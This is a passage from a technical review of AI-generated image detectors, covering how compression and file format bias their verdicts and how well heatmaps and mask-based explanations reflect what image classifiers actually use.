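Other work also suggests that such encoders are sensitive to compression. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity an encoder assigns to two images depends partly on their JPEG compression and on the camera model. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Its image representations separated compressed from uncompressed pictures almost perfectly, but using the names of the formats to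 tell them apart worked no better than chance.

### What the final detector still gets from compression

The final repair saved every image as a WebP, but this did not erase the traces of earlier formats. The fakes had previously been JPEGs, while the real photographs had already been WebPs. To measure the remaining traces, Kuturin and colleagues trained a small network on the 44 forensic features alone. It reached a PR-AUC of 0.7145, compared with 0.254 for guessing. When they instead assigned each file's final format at random, the score fell to 0.593.

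They describe the 0.7145 as a residual compression channel, which probably overstates the role of compression, because forensic features can also pick up traces of the generator itself, and those would be legitimate evidence. The final detector seems to make little use of the forensic features anyway, since adding them to the encoder's output raised its score by only 0.0009 in the same experiment.

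A more direct test is to recompress a finished file and see whether the verdict changes. Kuturin and colleagues scored 1,500 real and 1,500 generated images, each under eight encoding histories, such as one WebP pass, two WebP passes, or strong JPEG compression.

| | Detector after re-encoding only fakes | Final detector |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in an image's fake probability | 0.9988 | 0.0001 |
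| Images that crossed the threshold under some history | 59.0% | 33.0% |
| Generated images that did so | 97.5% | 59.1% |

A third of the images could still get either verdict from the final detector, depending on how they had been compressed, although the median suggests that compression hardly matters. For 59.1% of the generated images, at least one of the eight histories produced the verdict "real". A fraudster with access to the detector could re-save a picture until it passed. A lawyer whom Xiao quotes says that platforms often compress uploads and may lose the original information, so the verdict could also depend on whether the detector runs before or after that step.

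Kuturin and colleagues treat the native files as the decisive test because a detector would meet them in use. That is true of the fakes, but a customer would upload a genuine photograph before the marketplace had converted it to WebP. Their test with randomly assigned histories is fairer. There the final detector scored 0.977, compared with 0.846 for the detector trained after re-encoding only the fakes. (Half the images in this test were fakes, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

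### Format bias in other detectors

*BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) distinguishes bias from a lack of robustness. When compression destroys evidence, a detector becomes less certain about every image. Real images score higher and fakes score lower, so the two average shifts roughly cancel. When a detector uses compression as a cue, both classes shift in the same direction.

Ricker and colleagues showed this with three detectors trained on the same 1,600 photographs and generated images. They summed the two average shifts, giving each detector a score from 0 to 2. The score was 0.05 when images of both classes were randomly compressed in training, 1.06 when only real images were compressed, and 0.88 when only generated images were. Compressing a new image pushed it towards "real" for the detector trained with compressed real images and towards "fake" for the one trained with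 compressed generated images, much as with Kuturin and colleagues' converter.

A standard robustness test, which compresses both classes equally, would have missed the difference between the two biased detectors. Ricker and colleagues tested six published detectors for bias under compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and none was free of it. One of them, AIDE, became more accurate on one dataset as compression increased, while its scores for both classes drifted towards "real".

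Xu and colleagues measured how much detectors' performance changed when real and generated images swapped formats. For eight of ten trained detectors, the average change was between 5.7 and 35.7 percentage points of AUC, the chance that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one. The other two changed by 3.0 and 0.6 points, so detectors can avoid most of this format bias.

Biased test data can mislead even when a detector was never trained on real and fake images. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a method that scores an image by how well a pretrained network can reconstruct it. On a benchmark of JPEG photographs and uncompressed fakes, heavy compression seemed to raise detection AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. Half of this gain disappeared when they first saved every image as a high-quality JPEG, and most of the rest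 came from one old generator.

Matching the classes more closely can expose a different cue, as it did with the review photographs. Some researchers make a fake twin of each real photograph with an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses the picture into a short code and rebuilds it. The twins match the originals in content and size. But Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that the twins had more fine detail, probably because JPEG compression had removed it from the originals and the autoencoder had filled it back in.

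An existing detector flagged 93% of the twins, but far fewer after Chen and colleagues removed a little of the finest detail. The drop alone is ambiguous, since the removal could also have destroyed real traces of the generator. Their retraining experiment provides stronger evidence. They copied the originals' fine detail into the twins and blended in some of the originals' pixels. A detector trained on these modified twins averaged 95.5% on the GenImage benchmark, compared with 86.2% for one trained on ordinary twins.

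### When does a heatmap count as evidence?

Kuturin and colleagues made this entire diagnosis by re-encoding files and scoring them again. They used heatmaps only after repairing the detector, reasoning that if it still relied on compression, even a faithful heatmap would show the wrong cause.

A map counted as evidence only if deleting what it highlighted moved the detector's score more than deleting what a control map highlighted. The three control maps, made without consulting the detector, were random noise, a blob in the centre of the frame, and a map of the picture's edges. The deletion test used blur. A map's advantage was its own average drop in score minus the random map's, and the 95% interval for this advantage had to lie entirely above zero.

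On 100 locally edited photographs, no map passed for the detector trained after re-encoding only the fakes. That detector classified 96 of the photographs as real, leaving almost no "fake" verdicts to explain. On fully generated images, 2 of 13 maps passed, about as many as chance would produce over so many comparisons.

For the final detector, 12 of 17 maps passed on 200 edited photographs and 8 of 17 passed on 60 generated images. The 17 include two controls, centre and edge, which failed on both sets. Of the 15 real methods, only three failed on the edited photographs. All three were variants of Grad-CAM, and none showed an advantage on the generated images either.

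| Map | Deletion advantage, edited images | Deletion advantage, generated images | Pixel precision on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | – | 0.170 |
| Centre blob | +0.037 | −0.058* | 0.462 |
| Occlusion | +0.176* | +0.113* | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159* | +0.078* | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155* | +0.059* | 0.466 |
| Pooling decomposition | +0.045* | +0.052* | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | −0.042* | 0.112 |

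*The 95% interval excludes zero.

Kuturin and colleagues developed the region ensemble and the pooling decomposition. The ensemble combines three maps over small groups of similar neighbouring pixels, and the decomposition calculates how much each patch contributes to the encoder's summary of the image.

The way Kuturin and colleagues scale each drop is a more likely reason that so many more maps passed than the larger sample of edited photographs. They divide each drop by the difference between the detector's scores for the original and the fully blurred image. When blurring barely changes the score, that difference is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the noise. Doubling a sample should shrink an interval by a factor of about 1.4, but the interval for attention rollout shrank by a factor of eight. The failure of every map on the earlier detector is therefore weak evidence about the methods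 themselves.

Passing the test also means little for some of these maps. On edited images, the centre blob had an advantage of 0.037 over random noise and the pooling decomposition had 0.045, so the decomposition beat the noise but did not clearly beat the blob. The random-mask method RISE had the largest advantage on edited images, 0.177, but only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive evidence to display. The other 195 ranked the regions usefully but would have shown a moderator nothing.

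On generated images, deleting the centre changed the score less than deleting random patches. This resembles Wang and colleagues' backwards deletion test, where scattered damage affected the detector more than damage in one place. If the final detector also uses a cue spread over the whole frame, random noise is an unusually hard control to beat for any map that highlights a compact area. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM did badly here.

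### Why the right location is weak evidence

A moderator would probably trust a map that highlights the edited object. Kuturin and colleagues measured how well maps do this with pixel precision, which is the average precision with which a ranking of all pixels by the map's values picks out the edited area. Their region ensemble scored 0.466, the highest of any map scored on a full set of images, and the centre blob scored 0.462. People tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle, and edits tend to change the subject, so a blob in the centre tends to overlap the edited area.

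The ensemble scored higher than the blob on small edits (0.336 compared with 0.290) and lower on the very largest (0.743 compared with 0.925). It therefore adds some information on small edits, but a good average score on such images is almost no evidence that a map reflects the detector. Location and deletion also disagreed in the other direction, since the pooling decomposition passed the deletion test on both sets of images but located the edits less well than random noise.

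The reference area is also an uncertain target, because it is the region the editing tool was asked to change, and the tools often changed more. For edits made with OpenAI's gpt-image-2, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region. A detector can also classify an edited photograph correctly without using the edited object, if it responds to traces across the whole frame. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) attributes detectors' success on locally edited images to such traces. Its images all went through the same JPEG settings, so differences in format don't explain that result.

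### What replaces the deleted region

Deleting part of an image means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Kuturin and colleagues used blur, which favours occlusion because it also works by blurring. When they repeated the test on the earlier detector with the average colour instead, the region ensemble's advantage went from −0.84 to +1.80, and the other two region methods tested also changed from negative to positive.

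All of these intervals included zero under both replacements, and a few images dominated the averages. The reversal therefore reflects an unstable measurement more than a real change in which maps are best. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat the check on the final detector, so the 12 passes hold only for blur.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) traced some conflicts between deletion tests to the shape of the removed area, which can reveal information about the image. The problem extends beyond fake images. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, Grad-CAM was one of the two strongest methods in the deletion test, and which of the two ranked first depended on what replaced the removed area. For this reason, *MambaLIFT* (2026) runs its deletion test with both average colour and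 blur as replacements.

In other fields, a tester can fill the gap with realistic content from an image generator, which keeps the picture looking normal. That doesn't work for a fake-image detector, because the generated content would contain the traces it detects.

Kuturin and colleagues ran no user study, so they don't know whether any of their maps would help a moderator make better decisions. They present the region ensemble as a way to locate edits and state that it is not an explanation. The browser extension *DejAIvu* (2025) already shows such maps to the public, laying a gradient heatmap over every picture it classifies as AI-generated while the user browses.

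## Mask explanations that create their own evidence

In the deletion tests on review photographs, the tester started from a finished map and chose only what to put in the deleted regions. For a mask explanation, an optimiser also chooses the regions, making hundreds of small adjustments to the mask, each in whichever direction moves the class score. If the classifier reacts to some odd pattern that partial deletion can produce, the optimiser will tend to find it, and the finished picture will then contain an explanation artefact.

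### The objective, term by term

Fong and Vedaldi give every pixel a mask value m between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). They mix the image with a reference, which fills in for whatever the mask deletes. When the reference r is the average colour or random noise, each pixel x becomes

new pixel = m · x + (1 − m) · r

A third option is blur, where a lower m means a wider blur at that pixel. To find the smallest deletion that destroys the decision, the optimiser minimises

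λ · Σ(1 − m) + p(new image)

Here p is the classifier's probability for the target class, so a small p means that the evidence is gone. The sum is the total amount the mask deletes across the image, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of deletion. Without the sum, the optimiser could delete everything. To find the smallest region that is enough to keep the decision, it minimises λ · Σm − p instead.

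Anyone can check a mask explanation by giving the edited image back to the classifier, which is an advantage over a gradient map. Fong and Vedaldi did this with an image of a truck in which another method had highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was evidently not necessary for the classification.

### Why the search resembles an attack

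An adversarial attack follows the classifier's gradient to find small pixel changes that alter the prediction. An unconstrained mask search follows the same gradient but can only move each pixel towards the reference, which still allows many different changes to the image.

Take the linear classifier from the earlier worked example, with 150,528 colour values and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and an image that it scores at 50%. Suppose the reference is mid-grey, every value in the image lies 0.3 away from it, and each value has its own mask entry. Moving towards grey lowers the score for about half of the values. Set m to 0.99 for those 75,264 and leave the rest at 1. Each affected value moves by 0.003, which is less than one grey level, and the score falls by

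75,264 × 0.01 × 0.003 ≈ 2.3

The probability drops from 50% to 9%, and nobody could see the difference.

The penalty on mask size doesn't prevent this, because it measures the total amount of deletion. Here that is 75,264 × 0.01 ≈ 753 units, slightly less than completely deleting one 16 × 16 patch (768 values). Deleting that patch would typically move the score by only 0.08, because about half of its values would push the score up and half would push it down. By choosing each value separately, the optimiser gets about 27 times the effect for about the same total deletion.

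Fong and Vedaldi saw this happen with GoogLeNet. In one photograph, they expected the search to delete a pole, but with a constant colour as the reference, it left the pole in place and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, after which the network no longer recognised the image. In another, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. They found blur less prone to the problem than constant colour or noise, which can create sharp contrasts more easily.

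A viewer would at least notice marks in the sky. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives an example in which the mask changed a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that people can barely see the difference, yet the classifier stopped recognising the cat. With its contrast turned up, a mask like this would look like fine grain. The viewer might conclude that the classifier had relied on an imperceptible cue in the cat's fur, when the pattern came from the search for a mask.

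Even a plain patch of colour can add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal point out that filling a hole with green may suggest grass, and so raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. This artefact is visible and can arise without an adversarial search.

Fong and Vedaldi consider artefacts meaningful because they show how the network reacts to an edited image. But such an image would almost never occur in normal use, and the network's reaction to it doesn't explain why the network recognised a cup.

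### Coarse and smooth masks

The earliest defences restrict the mask's shape. Fong and Vedaldi optimise a mask of only 28 × 28 cells, enlarge it eightfold and blur it. They favour smooth masks by penalising total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values. They also shift the image by a few random pixels at each step, so a pattern that works only at one exact alignment scores poorly.

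The linear example shows why a coarse mask helps. If the mask must have one value throughout each 8 × 8 block, the optimiser can't pick out the individual values that lower the score, only blocks in which those values slightly outnumber the others. For the same total deletion, the score would then fall by about 0.13 instead of 2.3. A coarse mask therefore makes artefacts much weaker but doesn't rule them out.

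The same restriction stops the mask from marking fine detail that the classifier did use. If the evidence is a thin scratch on a patterned surface, a smooth mask has to include the pattern around it, and the viewer can't tell which of the two the classifier used.

Dabkowski and Gal also blame the heavy smoothing for blurry, imprecise masks. They instead train a second network on 250,000 images to predict a mask for any new image in a single pass. During training, the reference changes at random between a strong blur and a random colour with noise, so the network can't adapt to either. The masks are sharp despite having a quarter of the image's resolution, and the network can produce more than a hundred per second.

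Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their network could in theory still learn adversarial masks, but they consider this difficult in practice because one network has to find patterns that work across many images. They don't discuss the risk that the masking network has learned partly where objects are, and not only what the classifier uses. This may have happened, because the network starts from a ResNet-50 that already recognises objects, and its masks are neat enough to serve as outlines of the object. They found very similar masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which could mean that both classifiers use the same evidence or that the masking network outlines the same object whichever classifier it is explaining.

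One way to check a mask without editing pixels is to cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole highlighted region and give that crop to the classifier. This keeps patterns created by the mask out of the test. However, a classifier can also make a confident prediction from a small set of unaltered pixels that mean nothing to people, as a later section describes.

### Fixing the area in advance

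The penalties also create a problem, described in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019). The objective adds a class score, a mask size and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights on these terms give different masks, and there is no way to tell which mask is right.

Their solution is to fix the area, say at 20% of the image, and search for the region of that size that gives the highest score. To enforce the area, they sort the mask values from low to high and compare them with a target list of 80% zeros followed by 20% ones. A heavy penalty on the difference pushes the mask towards the right size and its values towards 0 or 1, since the target contains no intermediate values.

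The method builds a smooth mask from overlapping soft discs. Where discs overlap, the mask takes the highest value instead of the average. Averaging would dim a small marked spot, whereas the maximum keeps its centre at full strength and still limits how steeply the mask changes from pixel to pixel. The method repeats the search for six mask areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and reports the smallest one that scores at least as high as the untouched image.

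This removes the arbitrary trade-off but not the loss of detail. It also leaves some results hard to interpret. For a photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. Something in the background may have counted against "porcupine", or the blur around the region may have raised the score. The search selects for high scores, so it would favour the region in either case.

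### Limiting how each neuron can respond

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) presents FGVis, a method meant to preserve detail down to single pixels. FGVis gives each pixel a separate mask value for each colour channel. It puts no smoothness constraint on the mask and instead applies a constraint inside the network.

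A neuron here is one cell of a feature map, so it responds to one pattern at one place. Let h(x) be a neuron's response to the original image and h(e) its response to the explanation, which is the image after masking. FGVis aims for

0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x) when h(x) is zero or positive

h(x) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0 when h(x) is negative

for every neuron after every nonlinearity, apart from the final classification layer. Masking may weaken a response but not strengthen it or reverse its sign. If a neuron that detects wheels did not respond to the original image at some place, it should not respond there to the explanation.

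Wagner and colleagues enforce this through the gradient. On its way back from the class score to the mask, the gradient passes through each neuron, and FGVis applies the rule

gradient passed on = gradient received × 1 if h(e) is within the bounds, × 0 otherwise

For example, suppose a neuron's response to the original image was 2.0. If its response to the current explanation is 1.5, the gradient passes through and the search can use this neuron. If the response is 2.3, the rule blocks the gradient, so the search gains nothing by raising the response further. The method has no settings that need manual tuning.

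Neurons can still exceed the bound, because the rule doesn't change the network's forward calculation. Adjusting the mask through permitted neurons can push another neuron over its limit, and the rule then ignores that neuron without pulling it back. Wagner and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice.

The experiment used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs that the network classified with very high confidence. The goal of the search was to build evidence for a class that was not in the photograph, usually the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. The search started from plain grey and could restore the photograph's pixels in any proportion. A correct explanation of an absent class should stay empty.

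| Network | Absent class produced, no defence | Absent class produced, with FGVis rule |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% |

In one case, the undefended search turned a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, into a picture that VGG16 classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. With the rule in place, the explanation for "limousine" was blank. The 0.2% for VGG16 represents two images, both with low confidence, and Wagner and colleagues suspect these images contained some real evidence for the class.

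This is strong evidence that the rule stops the search from making up support for a class the network didn't predict. It is less informative about the more common case of explaining the predicted class. The relevant neurons have already responded to the original image, so the bound still allows a pattern that looks nothing like the object to keep some of them active. The explanation for "agama" was much sparser without the defence, which suggests that the search had been adding structure there too. The test doesn't measure how much of that structure remains with the defence.

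The extra detail can help find small lesions. Wagner and colleagues checked whether FGVis found the lesions that experts had marked on 89 photographs of the back of the eye. With the same overlap requirement for both methods, FGVis detected small red dots in 86% of the images that had them, compared with 50% for an earlier method that used coarse maps. It did worse than the earlier method on the three larger kinds of lesion, by 2 to 12 percentage points.

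FGVis also kept the yellow in pictures of school buses but often dropped the colour of minivans. To test whether VGG16 depended on the yellow, Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of the photographs. After the swap, 8.3% of 42 correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of 21 minivans. This test is more convincing than the FGVis explanations because it changes the photographs directly, without a mask.

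FGVis explanations for ResNet50 show a regular grid that isn't visible in the photograph and is fainter outside the object. Other gradient methods produce a similar grid for this network. The grid may reflect a real unevenness in how the network samples pixels, but a viewer would have no way to know that.

### Masking edges instead of pixels

A pixel mask can create a sharp edge anywhere by keeping one pixel and deleting its neighbour. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) presents ShearletX, which avoids this by masking larger building blocks. It represents the image as a sum of shearlets, which are small elongated wave patterns at many positions, widths and orientations. A long edge needs few shearlets because each one can lie along it. The mask multiplies each shearlet's strength by a number between 0 and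 1, leaving a picture made of the remaining edges, textures and smooth areas.

An earlier method, CartoonX, did the same with wavelets, which have only three orientations (vertical, horizontal and diagonal). It often left blurry patches that were hard to interpret. ShearletX adds a penalty on the total brightness of the remaining picture, which removes such patches unless the classifier needs them. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX could keep the harp and remove the child, while a smooth mask kept a region containing both.

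Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlets creates no new edges in a continuous image, meaning one with unlimited resolution. They examine how quickly the strengths of the shearlets at a point shrink as the shearlets get narrower. At an edge, the brightness jumps at every scale, so the strengths of the shearlets aligned with the edge shrink slowly. Where the image is smooth, the strengths shrink faster than any power of the shearlet's width. The mask multiplies each strength by a number between 0 and 1, which can make the strengths shrink faster but never more slowly, so it can't produce the slow shrinking that a new edge would require.

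The published proof skips a step. It treats the masked strengths as exactly the shearlet strengths of the new picture, but shearlets overlap, so analysing the new picture again would give somewhat different numbers. The conclusion probably still holds, because each shearlet mostly affects its close neighbours. The companion proof for wavelets uses patterns that don't duplicate each other's information, so the same step is exact there.

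Real images have a limited number of pixels, so the theorem is only a guide in practice. It also covers only edges. Removing some shearlets in a smooth area can leave soft ripples, and Kolek and colleagues note that ShearletX may distort a colour that the classifier doesn't need.

### Counting invented edges

To measure artefacts in ordinary digital images, Kolek and colleagues propose the hallucination score:

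edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image ÷ edge pixels in the image

Suppose an edge detector finds 5,000 edge pixels in a photograph. An explanation has 900 edge pixels, of which 850 are also in the photograph and 50 are new, so its score is 50 / 5,000 = 0.01. Another explanation has 3,000, of which 2,000 are new, and scores 0.4. Missing edges don't count because a mask is meant to leave things out, so an entirely black picture would score 0.

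They therefore pair the score with a measure of how efficiently an explanation keeps the decision, which divides the share of the class probability it retains by the share of the image's information it retains. An explanation that kept 90% of the probability with 5% of the information would score 18 on this measure.

One experiment compared four kinds of mask on 500 random ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had extremely high hallucination scores. In one example, such a mask created the outline of a barn that was not among the photograph's own edges. The smooth masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi scored almost 0. ShearletX and its wavelet counterpart scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but their worst scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks. At a score of about 0.01, very few invented edges are visible.

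ShearletX was also more efficient than the smooth masks on all three measures of information tested. On one of the three, however, the unconstrained masks were the most efficient. Artefacts can keep a class score high while using little information, so masks that create them would score well on an efficiency measure alone.

Another limitation of the hallucination score is that it counts only what an edge detector picks up. Changes as faint as those in the tabby cat might produce no detectable edges and score 0, even though they decide the classifier's answer. A score of 0 therefore doesn't rule out invisible artefacts in an explanation.

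ShearletX is also slow. For one small network, it took 54.26 seconds per image, compared with 11.61 for the smooth mask and 0.13 for Grad-CAM. Its mask has 49 shearlet strengths for every pixel, or about 3.2 million values for a 256 × 256 image.

### Filling the gap with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show that a classifier can react strongly to the unfamiliar look of grey patches. When they greyed out the background of a photograph of a freight car, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible. A heatmap made from such images could easily show the background as evidence for the class when it wasn't.

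They instead fill each gap with an inpainter, a generative model that generates plausible content based on the surrounding image. To compare ways of removing an object, they removed the bird from 1,000 photographs and checked how often a classifier still identified the bird correctly.

| What replaced the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
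| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur leaves a lot of evidence behind. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred whole images, the average probability of the correct class across 2,000 photographs was still 0.32. Noise lowered the probability more than inpainting did, but that may also be because the noise confused the classifier. The better argument for inpainting is that its results look like photographs and don't show the outline of the removed bird, which stays visible with a grey or blurred patch.

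Kolek and colleagues deliberately avoid inpainting because, if the inpainter can reconstruct a deleted part, the mask can delete it without lowering the predicted probability, even when the classifier relies on that part. Agarwal and Nguyen's freight car is an example. When a patch covered part of the car, the inpainter completed the car. The probability is then unlikely to fall much, so the map may rate the covered part as unimportant.

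The problem depends on whether the search is for the smallest region to keep or the smallest region to delete. In a keep search, the inpainter has to invent the entire background around an object, and in Agarwal and Nguyen's tests on birds it filled the background with stray feathers and beaks. In a deletion search, it has to replace the object with background, which is much closer to what it learned to do, so Agarwal and Nguyen recommend deletion. This doesn't fully answer Kolek and colleagues' objection, since a deletion search has to pass through stages where only part of the object is missing.

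### When the position of the mask gives away the answer

All the masks so far explain a fixed classifier. Some methods train two networks together, a selector that picks a few pixels and a predictor that classifies the image from those pixels alone. Because the predictor is trained on masked images, it avoids the artefacts that masking causes in a classifier trained on whole ones. But *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found that the selector can encode the class in its choice of pixels, and the predictor can learn to decode it.

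MNIST images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 positions for only ten classes. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify a digit as a 3 and pick a position that it uses only for 3s. The predictor learns which positions go with which digit, so it can identify the digit from the selected pixel's position, regardless of brightness. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the training objective reaches its optimum when the selector picks at most one pixel.

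To detect the code, they train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels missing. The positions of the missing pixels carry no information about the digit, so the evaluator has to learn from the values of the remaining pixels. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the selector using a predictor trained in a similar way.

| Selection method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
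|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A single pixel gave 96% accuracy when the predictor had learned the code, but accuracy was roughly at chance otherwise. On chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart, accuracy from L2X's selections fell from 75.0% to 54.0% without the code, with chance at about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method averaged 2.29.

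In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) point out that REAL-X finds the pixels that matter to its own predictor, which may not be the ones that matter to the classifier being explained. Learning to predict from random subsets is also difficult when there are many pixels. Qin and colleagues instead train a generative model to rebuild a full image from the selected pixels, then give that image to the original classifier. They replace missing pixels with random values from the dataset, which makes it harder to tell which pixels were selected. But the generative model is trained together with the selector and rewarded for the right class, so the two could in principle still learn a shared code.

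A code can also hide part of the evidence while showing the rest. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) give an example in *Hide&Seek* where ice cream sells only when the temperature reaches 25°C. A selector could replace the temperature with 0 on every warm day. The predictor then treats 0 as meaning warm and predicts correctly, while the explanation for those days lists the temperature as unimportant. They prove, in a more general setting than Jethani and colleagues covered, that the usual training objective can favour leaving out features that matter.

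Their method fills each gap with a random draw from the values that the feature normally takes, so that no single value signals "deleted". They observed no leakage in their experiments, including one with strongly correlated financial data. Photographs may be harder, because neighbouring pixels are usually so similar that a randomly drawn pixel stands out as noise, and a predictor could learn to recognise the gaps from that noise.

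*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. An explanation encodes the label when the choice of which inputs to show carries information about the label beyond the values shown. Without encoding, viewers see all the informative inputs used to make the explanation. Puli and colleagues also prove that EVAL-X, although it detects the one-pixel code, doesn't always rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. The same is true of ROAR, a common test that retrains a classifier on masked images, because the classifier can learn the code. The paper's own score, STRIPE-X, does rank them correctly.

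Attribution methods that don't learn a selector can have the same problem. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested masks from standard attribution methods on artificial logic tasks, where the relevant inputs are known. Several methods rarely passed information through the choice of which inputs to mask on the simpler tasks, but the masks did so consistently on the more complex ones.

### When the highlighted region contains the rest of the picture

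Research from 2026 describes a leak in the opposite direction, in classifiers that explain their predictions by pointing to parts of the image, such as a bird's beak. Many of these classifiers use a vision transformer, which mixes information between image patches in every layer. The representation of the "beak" patch that the classifier uses may therefore include information about the whole bird and its background.

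*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests for this by processing each highlighted region in isolation, so that no information from the rest of the image can affect it. The table gives accuracy on two of the datasets, flowers and dog breeds.

| Classifier | Normal | Regions isolated | Isolated, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT, flowers | 96.3% | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| ProtoViT, dogs | 83.8% | 0.9% | 8.0% |
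| PDiscoFormer, flowers | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| PDiscoFormer, dogs | 85.7% | 28.6% | 75.3% |

The middle column overstates the problem, because a network that has never seen isolated regions may fail on them for that reason alone. After retraining, which makes the comparison fairer, PDiscoFormer recovers most of its accuracy, so its regions contain most of the necessary evidence. ProtoViT doesn't, and its highlighted parts show very little of what the classifier used.

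The leak can also make the highlighted region smaller. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) explains that a model can highlight one small, distinctive patch and rely on the leak for everything else. When the researchers blocked the leak during training but still let the gradient reach the surrounding patches, the regions grew to cover more of the relevant part.

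### Real cues that nobody can see

The defences against artefacts block patterns that the original image did not support. A faint trace from an image generator is in the original image, so they do not block it. With FGVis, the neurons that detect the trace have already responded to the original, so the bound allows them to respond again. The explanation would be fine grain, which is correct but no more informative to the viewer than a noisy gradient map. ShearletX can keep the fine shearlets that make up the trace, and the hallucination score will be low because the mask has added nothing that was not in the original image.

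Smooth masks handle such a cue worst because they make it look like a clear answer. In the linear example from the beginning, a shift of one grey level across the whole image raised the score to 5.9. Suppose that blurring undoes the shift and changes nothing else. Leaving any 20% of the image unblurred then gives a score of about 1.2 and a probability of 77%. A search with a fixed area still has to return a region of that size, and small irregularities or the starting point would determine its location. If the region landed on a face, the viewer would probably look for something wrong with the face.

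Moving the finished mask to other parts of the image would show whether its location matters. If the score hardly changes, the classifier's evidence is spread out and the highlighted location is meaningless.

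## Filtering high frequencies out of gradient maps

The grain in a gradient map can be noise or a cue too fine to see, and the map alone doesn't show which. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) treat most of the grain as noise and remove it with a filter they call FORGrad.

White-box methods, such as the plain gradient map and SmoothGrad, propagate the gradient of the class score back through the whole network. Black-box methods, such as occlusion and RISE, change parts of the image and record how the class score changes. Averaged over 1,000 images, the white-box maps had more power at high spatial frequencies than the black-box maps, and they tended to score lower on faithfulness.

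Faithfulness here means the insertion score minus the deletion score. The deletion score is the average class probability during a deletion test. The insertion score is the same average during a test that starts from a blank image and adds pixels back, highest-ranked first. A good map gets a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

A map's graininess is only loosely related to a low score. On ResNet50, the white-box method VarGrad scored 0.36 without filtering, higher than three of the four black-box methods. Occlusion, a black-box method, scored 0.20, barely above the plain gradient's 0.18.

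### How max-pooling makes a checkerboard

Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps from stage to stage, often by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. If a block contains 3, 7, 1 and 4, max-pooling outputs 7. A slight change to the 7 changes the output by the same amount, and a slight change to any other value has no effect. During backpropagation, the 7 therefore receives the whole gradient and the other three values receive zero. Average-pooling would output 3.75, and each value would receive a quarter of the gradient.

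Two rounds of max-pooling with nothing in between would send the whole gradient to one cell in 16, and three rounds to one in 64. Real networks have convolutions between the rounds, which spread each spike over neighbouring cells and leave a checkerboard-like pattern. Striding, where a filter skips positions, has a similar effect. If a filter three cells wide moves two cells at a time, it covers every second cell twice and the others once. This may also explain the regular grid that Wagner and colleagues found in their ResNet50 explanations.

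Muzellec and colleagues measured the gradient's spectrum at every layer of a ResNet50. High-frequency power jumped at each downsampling step. It also did so in an untrained network, which has learned no cues, so the architecture alone can make gradient maps grainy. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the jumps shrank considerably. They found similar results in VGG16.

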